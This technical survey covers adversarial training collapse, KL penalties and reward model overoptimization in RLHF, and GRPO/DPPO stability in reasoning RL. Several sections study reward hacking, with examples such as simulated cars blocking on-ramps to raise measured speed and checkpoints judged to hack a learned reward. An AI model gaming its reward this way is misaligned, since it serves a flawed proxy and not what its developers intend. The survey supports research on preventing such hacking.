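Teymourian and colleagues argue that repeatedly training with the same perturbation size contributes to collapse. They tested a collapsed model with FGSM perturbations of different sizes, and its accuracy was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255. The model had learned to resist only particular sizes. Varying the size may therefore help a one-step search. PGD works without this variation because it can follow a curved loss to its peak over several steps.

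*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor triggered by the FGSM perturbation itself.

### A slower decline that PGD does not prevent

PGD training has a different problem, which *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet with a radius of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

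This is ordinary overfitting, in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises. In catastrophic overfitting, the model fails against PGD even on training images, because it has fitted one kind of attack.

A better inner search does not solve robust overfitting. Smaller weight updates are not an obvious fix either, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall soon after a scheduled cut in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate more gradually, but robust accuracy still fell, and its peak was lower.

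The most reliable remedy tested was early stopping, which keeps the model saved before the decline. It let ordinary PGD training match TRADES, a newer method whose reported advantage had depended on the same practice. Used alone, weight penalties and changes to the training images did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabeled images sometimes did better, but the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

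Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign for up to 200 epochs without catastrophic overfitting, but robust accuracy on test images still declined slightly after 30 epochs.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) gives a common explanation, that the model forgets features shared by several classes. The measured use of these features had almost disappeared after a catastrophic collapse, which fits the explanation, but the collapse could also have caused the loss.

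### Fast methods in 2026

One-step training can now come close to PGD in robust accuracy. Pan and Yao (2026) compared over twenty methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, using the same networks and training schedule and running each method three times. On CIFAR-10, the one-step methods NuAT and LIET reached 50.1% and 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best PGD version reached 50.5% but took more than twice as long.

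That PGD version also kept a running average of its weights. Without averaging, PGD training scored only 44.3%. Pan and Yao used the checkpoint with the best validation result both with and without averaging, so averaging improved the score beyond what early stopping achieved. They did not test whether it did so by reducing robust overfitting.

Choosing the best checkpoint also hides collapses. Plain FGSM scored 37.3% in the benchmark, but when Pan retrained it under the same protocol, all three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Some instability is still visible in the results, where the three runs of a method called ELLE averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points.

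Pan then examined how the weights change during a collapse. Over 100 updates, plain FGSM's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The robust accuracy of a running average of the weights, covering roughly the last five epochs, stayed at 44% to 46%. Along the straight line between the averaged and collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but the collapsed end had lost about three quarters of its robust accuracy. An admissibility condition based on the training loss could therefore accept the updates that cause the collapse.

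Pan's remedy instead uses robust accuracy, measured after each epoch against ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the method resets the weights to their running average. Accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but it dipped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of each collapse. This leaves a narrow margin for setting the threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

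Pan applied the reset to a new one-step method that, without it, collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy was 50.5%. But the reset was triggered in only one of those runs, and Pan notes that even adding measurement code can change which runs collapse. Four runs without a collapse are statistically consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

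The reset does not fix plain FGSM, whose running average eventually deteriorates too. With the reset, plain FGSM reached only 38.3%, about what the benchmark had obtained by choosing the best checkpoint. Pulling the weights toward their average throughout training was not a reliable substitute for the reset. A weak pull failed in one of five runs, and a stronger pull failed in the one run where Pan tried it.

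The reset also works only if accuracy on attacked validation images drops when the model collapses. In one of the unguarded runs that failed, that accuracy stayed near 59% until the end of training, while accuracy on test images under AutoAttack was 7.6%.

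## Penalties for leaving a reference model, and errors in the reward

TRPO and PPO measure distance from a recent policy, so a model can move any distance from its starting point over many updates. When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually add a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward is still accurate. It helps when errors in the reward are mild, but it can fail when they are rare and extreme. Even with a correct reward, the penalty doesn't stop a model from losing its best answers.

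### The penalized objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The policy then learns to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here averages over answers that the policy itself writes.

If the policy could take any form, the best one would multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The better answer's probability rises to 73% with β = 1, at a KL of 0.11 nats, and to more than 99.99% with β = 0.1, at a KL of 0.69 nats.

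If the reward is bounded, the penalty limits how far the best policy can drift from the reference in total. The penalty is zero at the reference, so the best policy's expected reward must exceed the reference's by at least β × KL. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence can be at most 10 nats. If the reward has no upper limit, there is no such cap.

The KL penalty does not limit the size of a single update. Its gradient is zero at the reference model, where training starts, so it has no effect on the first gradient step. If a step is too long, the penalty takes effect only afterward, when the policy may already be producing bad data. RLHF therefore often combines the penalty with PPO's ratio clipping.

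### Measured and true reward

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as a policy moves away from such answers. Human judgments of every answer would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for the human judges. It labeled pairs of answers, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights learned from those labels. A policy with 1.2 billion weights then trained on a proxy's scores, while the gold model's scores served as the true reward.

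The true reward rose at first, then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed these curves, with a and b fitted separately for each method:

- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).
- Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: d(a − bd).

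The true reward falls more slowly than it rises. It returns to its starting level when KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak under the formula for reinforcement learning, and 4 times under the formula for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward fell later and more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL for a policy with 6 billion weights as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner.

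Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, whatever the value of β. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, which had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one but no more true reward. They warn that this may depend on their settings. They also noticed that PPO's limit, measured from a recent policy, slowed the drift from the starting model and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

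Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise both follow bell curves, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise but still raises the true reward. A fall requires errors that get worse on answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

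### How far a given amount of data supports

Later studies found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula.

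Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the KL limit should depend on the number of comparisons, M. They model true rewards as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two separate limits then apply:

- Raising the average reward by g standard deviations costs at least g²/2 nats, so a KL of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average.

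The smaller of the two limits determines the gain, so the useful KL grows only with the logarithm of the data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises log 2M from 7.1 to 13.3. If every compared answer is relevant to the prompt, 500 times as much data supports less than twice the KL. If only a tenth are relevant, the logarithm rises from 4.8 to 11.0, so the useful KL is smaller throughout but grows 2.3-fold.

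Their tests used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak true reward grew roughly in line with √log M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted nearly as well. These tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so they show how much reward is possible at a given KL, but not how much training would achieve.

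### Errors with heavy tails

The bell curve matters in that argument. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as true quality V plus an error X. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any KL limit, however small, some policy within the limit has an arbitrarily high average reward. If V is light-tailed and the KL limit is tiny, such a policy is barely better than the reference, because a tiny KL can raise the average of a light-tailed quantity only a little.

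The proof moves a small amount of probability to outputs with very large errors. Raising the total probability of errors above t to c/t adds about c to the average error, because each of those outputs has an error of at least t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the reward error X on the reference model's outputs satisfies P(X > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. The reference then produces an error above one million once in a trillion outputs, and the average size of such an error is two million. Moving 0.1% of the probability to these outputs makes them a billion times more likely. But KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 21, and weights it by 0.001. The total KL divergence is 0.020 nats, about twice what TRPO usually allows in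 a single update, and the average error rises by 2,000.

| Errors above | New probability | KL (nats) | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.020 | 2,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.034 | 2 million |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 2,000 |

A stronger penalty does not help. Even at β = 1,000, the policy in the second row receives a reward of 2 million and a penalty of 34, and higher thresholds make the reward even larger relative to the penalty.

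With an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), the same 0.020 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.21. Moving 0.1% of the probability to the most extreme trillionth of outputs raises it by only 0.03, because errors there average about 29.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β falls to zero.

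The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In the example, a policy learning from its own samples would need about a trillion outputs to see one of the extreme errors. It could find one sooner if moderately overrated outputs led step by step to more extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues also note that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that the policy may well move far from the reference and gain some true quality on the way.

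### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia with 1.4 billion weights and one called Starling with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a chat model's texts are a more realistic reference.

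Random sampling is unlikely to find outputs that occur once in a trillion, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored about 2.2, against 0.3 for ordinary text, and was extremely unlikely under the chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so there may be others that Starling overrates more.

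These results suggest that heavy tails did not cause the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the reward model's errors depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right except on middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1. On those, its errors are light-tailed and average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is still about a million times more likely to come from an overrated middling answer than from an excellent one, so selecting for very high scores yields answers of quality 1 at best.

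A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, and then the theorem no longer applies. The cap is harmless if the extreme scores are errors. If they are real, as in a trading program whose profits and losses are heavy-tailed, the cap removes the incentive to avoid a huge loss.

Replacing KL with a different divergence may also help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a Rényi divergence. The best policy then reweights answers by a power of their reward instead of an exponential. At a fixed divergence, this prevents unlimited reward when the tails are somewhat heavier than exponential, but the proof does not extend to tails as heavy as 1/t².

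### A chi-squared limit on behavior

KL penalizes extreme outputs only lightly because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the first row of the table, where KL was 0.020, chi-squared is about one million.

A limit on chi-squared also limits how far the average of any quantity can move, to at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference. If P(X > t) = 1/t³, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a chi-squared of 0.02 allows the average error to rise by at most 0.12, while a KL of 0.02 allows it to rise by any amount. With the 1/t² tail, the standard deviation is infinite, so this bound no longer limits the rise.

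Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a guarantee on this. They assume that measured and true reward have a correlation of r on the reference policy's own behavior, and allow them to differ by any amount elsewhere. Counting both rewards in standard deviations under the reference, they proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in measured reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

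With r = 0.6, a policy that gains 0.9 in measured reward at a chi-squared of 1 is guaranteed to gain at least 0.17 in true reward. A policy that gains 1.5 at a chi-squared of 4 has no guarantee of improving, because its lower bound is −0.17. The guarantee also requires the policy to avoid anything the reference never does.

The chi-squared here compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual RLHF penalty compares only the actions chosen within each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a gain in true reward. For a chatbot that answers only once, the two comparisons are the same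 because there are no later situations to reach.

They tested five tasks with flawed rewards. In the traffic task, the measured reward was average speed, but the true goal was short commutes. With no limit, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

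| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL on actions | KL on behavior | Chi-squared on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as on actions | 16.94 |

Every limit prevented the collapse that occurred without one. On the glucose task, nearly all of the further gain came from comparing behavior instead of actions, while on the tomato task most of it came from using chi-squared. In RLHF, the advantage of chi-squared is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence for changing standard practice. All these figures depend on choosing the penalty strength by its true reward, which a developer does not know.

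The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' behavior is hard to compute, so the method trains a second network to tell their behavior apart and estimates the divergence from its output. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this network had received too few updates. Its estimates were too low in unfamiliar situations, and the policy still reached some situations that the reference never did. Training the network for longer reduced this problem. Their own method optimizes for the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation r, and it did better in the worst case. It also needs a value for r, and they note that there is no principled way to choose one.

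### Losing the best answer while reward rises

All of these failures start from errors in the reward, but *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that occurs with correct rewards and no noise. The paper studies coverage, which is how readily a model produces the best answer. A model that gives the best answer one time in six needs six attempts on average to find it.

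A case with three answers shows how coverage can shrink. Each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to exp(score). The answers are:

- The best answer, with a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%.
- A decent answer, with a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%.
- A bad answer, with a reward of 0 and a probability of 30%.

The average reward is 0.64, so the advantages are 0.36, 0.26 and −0.64. REINFORCE, which follows the ordinary gradient, changes each score in proportion to probability times advantage. This product is 0.036 for the best answer and 0.156 for the decent one, whose score rises more because it is more probable. After three updates with a step size of 1, the average reward has risen to 0.77, but the best answer's probability has fallen to 9.2%.

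In this small case the best answer later recovers. Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which it almost disappears first. For any target gap ε up to 1/64 between the policy's reward and the highest possible reward, there is a problem with a single prompt and the following properties:

1. The starting model gives a best answer at least one time in six.
2. During training, the probability of a best answer falls to about exp(−c/√ε) for some constant c, while the average reward keeps rising.
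3. The number of updates needed to reach the target grows at least in proportion to the inverse of that probability.

This holds for exact gradients, any step size up to 0.2, and a KL penalty of any strength. Smaller steps only make the run longer. Drawing 30 answers from the untrained model and keeping the best would succeed more than 99% of the time.

The KL penalty fails here partly because of its direction. It averages over the new policy's answers, so an answer that the policy has stopped giving contributes almost nothing. If the reference gives the best answer one time in six, a policy that never gives it, but otherwise keeps the reference's proportions, is only 0.18 nats from the reference. At β = 0.01, the penalty subtracts 0.002 from the reward. A much larger β would keep the policy too close to the reference to reach the target, which requires β of order ε or smaller. The gradient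 that would restore a lost answer is also multiplied by the answer's probability, so it is weakest when the answer has almost disappeared.

### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses a strong penalty but updates the reference model. They train the policy until it is close to the best policy under the penalty for leaving the current reference, then make it the new reference and repeat. They call this approximate policy mirror descent.

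An exact round multiplies every answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. The factor depends on the reward, not on how common the answer already is, so the best answer always gains. In the three-answer case with β = 1, its probability rises from 10% to 13% after one round, 18% after three and 96% after fifty.

In practice, each round is solved only approximately, and errors can build up. Huang and colleagues proved that after T rounds the gap to the highest reward is at most β log(2C)/T, where C is the average number of attempts the starting model needs to find a best answer. They also proved that, on most prompts, every policy along the way gives a best answer at least half as often as the starting model did. For C = 6, β = 1 and T = 100, the gap is at most 0.025, and the second result holds for at least 79% of prompts. But with these values, both results require each round to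 end within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its exact solution, which no one would check or achieve in a practical run.

For policies that adjust only a final layer on top of fixed features, a version of PPO with resets and no clipping gets within ε of the best possible reward in a number of gradient steps that grows as 1/ε³. On the constructed problem, the number for REINFORCE grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Ignoring constants, the two are equal when ε is about 0.003, so the guarantee for PPO matters most when a run must get very close to the best possible reward.

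Clipping also serves a different purpose in this analysis than in PPO. It limits how much a few large importance ratios can distort the estimate, while the penalty keeps each round easy to optimize. When β equals the largest reward, the theory uses a clipping range of 0.14 to 7.4, far wider than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2. The range narrows as the penalty gets stronger.

DeepSeek's training and the ProRL method already reset the reference model periodically, and Moonshot's objective for its Kimi models has the same effect. But these runs differ from the theory in important ways. Language models use far more complex networks than the theory assumes. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, while the theory calls for nearly solving each round. The theory also treats a whole answer as a single action.

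### What resets give up when the reward is wrong

Resetting the reference model removes the limit on total drift. Over k exact rounds, the updates multiply each answer's original probability by exp(k × reward/β), as a single round with a penalty of β/k would. Ten rounds at β = 0.1, with a reset after each, therefore allow as much movement as one fixed penalty of 0.01.

A wrong reward will move the policy just as far as a correct one. Suppose the reward model in the three-answer case overrates the bad answer and gives it a reward of 1.1. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the bad answer's probability rises from 30% to 34%, and the true average reward falls from 0.64 to 0.60. After fifty resets of the reference, the bad answer has a probability of 99.8% and the true average reward is close to zero. With the correct reward, the same fifty resets gave the best answer a probability of 96%.

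In actual training, resets may work better than the formula suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets in RLHF with a weaker fixed penalty. Both gave about the same measured reward, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The formula describes only the final policy, so the paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes.

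A fixed reward model can still guide a policy only so far. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers is no longer a consistent estimate for the policy's answers after the first update. Even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers may therefore not lead to the best policy. Resetting the reference moves the policy further from those comparisons without adding new ones.

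Collecting new comparisons as the policy moves is a more direct remedy. If a run covers the same total distance d in k stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' fitted formula predicts an extra true reward of b·d·log k. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up across stages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining, using a gold model to score the results. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. The most reliable variant restarted the policy from the original model each round and trained it with the new reward model. This removed the accumulated drift but left the policy less room to improve.

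## Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with and without a bound

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check each attempt, so the reward has few of the errors of a learned reward model. Training on such rewards can still collapse. One cause is the small difference between the token probabilities computed by the sampling software and the training software. In one set of tests, a limit on policy change prevented collapse only when the change was measured from the probabilities used in sampling. In another, training without a limit stayed stable once the two programs computed exactly the same probabilities.

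### Group relative policy optimization

Most of these runs use GRPO, a version of PPO that compares answers to the same prompt instead of using a critic. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, typically 8 or 16. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

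Suppose seven of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the eighth earns 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.875, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.33, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. The wrong answer may contain many correct steps, and GRPO penalizes them as strongly as the mistake. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the wrong answer's advantage −0.875.

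### Why two programs disagree

Developers use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders, and their results can differ because computers round after every operation. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first and then the 1,000 gives 1,001.

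Researchers call this difference training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes two sources. The programs use different code for the same operations, and even identical code can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the average difference was small, but the largest gaps in log-probability were close to 1, or a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

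The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer sends a token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A rounding error can change which experts a layer selects, and that changes everything computed afterward. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary (dense) one, using the 256 most likely next tokens at each of 6,000 positions in generated text. The two programs' log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 for 0.003% of these tokens in the dense model and 9.9% in the mixture-of-experts model, where the largest difference was 10.5, a factor of about 35,000 in probability.

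The two programs chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers. At the 8% of positions where they agreed in every layer, the differences were smaller but still spread three times as widely as in the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that disagreements earlier in the text may carry over to later positions. They conclude that routing greatly amplifies the mismatch but is not its only source.

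### The anchor experiments

A limit on policy change can be set relative to the probabilities that the sampling software recorded (the rollout policy). Open-source code commonly sets it relative to the probabilities that the training software recomputes for the same model instead.

Qi and colleagues compared the two anchors in the test described earlier, on 1,460 solvable problems. The algorithm took four gradient steps on each batch of 64 problems, with eight answers per problem. They trained in a low-precision number format to make numerical issues easier to see. The learning rate was around one millionth, which might seem too small to need a limit.

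| Limit on policy change | Anchor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Collapsed |
| None, importance ratios capped at 3 | None | Collapsed sooner |
| Ratio clipping | Recomputed | Collapsed |
| Ratio clipping, importance ratios capped at 3 | Recomputed | Collapsed sooner |
| Limit on KL | Recomputed | Collapsed |
| Limit on KL or total variation | Rollout | Stable, near-perfect reward |

In the unbounded runs, the mismatch grew during training until performance collapsed. In the stable runs, it stayed low throughout.

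A limit anchored to recomputed probabilities doesn't account for differences between the sampling and training software. Suppose the sampling software gave a token a probability of 0.95, the training software recomputes it as 0.60, and training then lowers it to 0.40. The probability has fallen by 0.55 from the rollout policy's value, but by only 0.20 from the recomputed value. Before the first gradient step, the recomputed difference is exactly zero, so only a limit anchored to the rollout policy can trigger.

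The two rows with capped ratios show that a bound can also do harm. Capping the importance ratio at 3 reduces noise but gives less weight to the tokens with the largest ratios, which are mostly rare. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting bias caused the earlier collapses.

### A few harmful updates

To find out which updates cause collapse, Qi and colleagues started from the unbounded algorithm and blocked as few updates as possible. Their rule applied only to answers with a negative advantage, and it dropped a token's gradient if the token's probability was already at least 0.5 below its value in the rollout policy.

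This was enough to keep training stable, although the rule blocked at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose, and the run eventually collapsed. A run with a threshold of 0.5 measured from the recomputed probabilities also collapsed.

The rule never affects a token whose original probability was below 0.5, and it does not limit increases in probability. So in this test, the damage came from repeatedly penalizing tokens that the model had originally given high probability. Qi and colleagues suggest that such penalties corrupt the model's existing knowledge. They are common in GRPO because it penalizes the correct steps in a failed answer along with the wrong ones.

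### The case against ratio clipping

Qi and colleagues argue that ratio clipping is a poor fit for language models because it measures relative change in a vocabulary where most tokens are rare. They compare two changes in a sampled token's probability. The last column applies a total variation limit of 0.15, the value they used in the test above.

| Change in probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Clipping at 0.2 | TV limit of 0.15 |
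|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Blocked | Allowed |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allowed | Blocked |

The second change moves about 19 times as much probability as the first, but it is the one that clipping allows.

Their alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), drops a token's gradient when two conditions hold:

- The gradient would move the token's probability further from its value in the rollout policy.
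- The divergence between the rollout policy and the current policy at that position is above a threshold δ.

Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO approximates it. The binary version groups all tokens except the sampled one, which makes the total variation equal to the change in the sampled token's probability. Another version tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately and groups the rest.

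The binary version of the divergence limits the absolute change in a token's probability to δ. That change equals the original probability times |ratio − 1|, so the rule is ratio clipping with a width of δ divided by the original probability. For δ = 0.15, the width is 0.152 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1,500 for one with probability 0.0001.

Like PPO, the binary version can miss changes in the probabilities of actions that were not sampled. In the earlier three-action example, the sampled action kept its probability of 0.5 while the other two changed, so the binary divergence is zero although the true total variation is 0.199. The version with 20 tokens would detect this change, but in Qi and colleagues' tests it did no better than the binary one.

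DPPO also does not guarantee that the policy stays within δ. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out that the rule acts only after the policy has left the trust region. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes that DPPO changes PPO's test of distance but keeps its test of direction. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tightens the limit within an answer as earlier tokens drift.

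### Results on larger models

Qi and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights on about 13,000 mathematics problems, in five setups. All methods used the rollout policy as the anchor. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with better results in all five. GRPO collapsed in one setup, on a mixture-of-experts model that had already been trained to reason. A method with no limit on policy change collapsed in another.

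Their experiments directly support the first half of their case against clipping. In a smaller model, they removed the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and learning became much faster. The tokens that GRPO clipped most often included digits, mathematical symbols, and words such as "Wait" and "Thus" that introduce a reasoning step. Removing both the upper and lower limits on the ratio for rare tokens worked best. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy and reward later fell.

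The claim that clipping is too lenient on common tokens does not explain the results at scale. Most of the large total-variation runs used a threshold of 0.2, which would allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. GRPO blocked any fall of more than 20% of a token's original probability, which is at most 0.2, so DPPO was at least as permissive as GRPO for every fall. For rises, DPPO was stricter only for tokens that started between about 0.74 and 0.80. Training was more stable with the looser limit, so the benefit probably came from letting the probabilities of rare tokens change more.

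The KL version of DPPO, with a threshold of 0.05 nats, is much stricter on common tokens. A token's probability can fall from 0.99 only to about 0.92 before the rule blocks further decreases. This version also did better than GRPO, so strictness on common tokens did not determine the outcome in these runs.

DPPO doesn't protect against a flawed reward. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-weight model using scores from a learned reward model. DPPO's average score was 51 at step 150, compared with 37 for GRPO, and rose to 70 by step 450. But later checkpoints did worse on a separate test of answer quality, which Qi and colleagues took as a sign of reward hacking. They reported the test result from step 150.

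### Training without clipping

In PPO and GRPO, the importance ratio weights each token's gradient to correct for the change in policy, and it also determines whether clipping removes that gradient. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, removed each of these roles separately. They trained a 3-billion-weight model with two gradient updates per batch on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

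Removing the weight made little difference to GRPO, but removing the clip made training unstable within 300 steps. Dr. GRPO, however, reached a final reward of 0.74 with both, 0.71 without the weight and 0.73 without the clip.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the updates. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes them larger when nearly all answers have the same reward. In the example with one failure among eight answers, that failure counts three times as much in GRPO as in Dr. GRPO. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether Dr. GRPO stays stable without clipping in longer runs or on other tasks.

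Clipping has no effect when the algorithm takes only one gradient step per batch, because every ratio is 1 at the first step. In their experiments with this setting, GRPO improved at first but collapsed within 800 steps. A weak KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.001, did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. The one-step setting also led to a sharp decline late in training with a different model on mathematics problems.

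The ratio is exactly 1 only because the training software recomputes the old probabilities. If the ratio were measured from the rollout policy instead, some ratios would differ from 1 even with one step per batch, and a limit could act on them. The experiment shows that a recomputed anchor leaves single-step training without a bound, but not that the missing bound caused the collapse, because the mismatch was also present.

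### Whether a likelihood gate is a bound on distance

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), uses only the current policy, not the old one. It ignores an entire answer if the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under the current policy is above −0.15. That threshold corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.86, so LGPO discards answers the model is already confident about, whether they are right or wrong.

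LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch. In ordinary training with several updates, it roughly matched GRPO on mathematics benchmarks, averaging 26.0% against GRPO's 25.5% for one model and 34.0% against 33.0% for another. GRPO took about 18% longer because it had to recompute the old probabilities.

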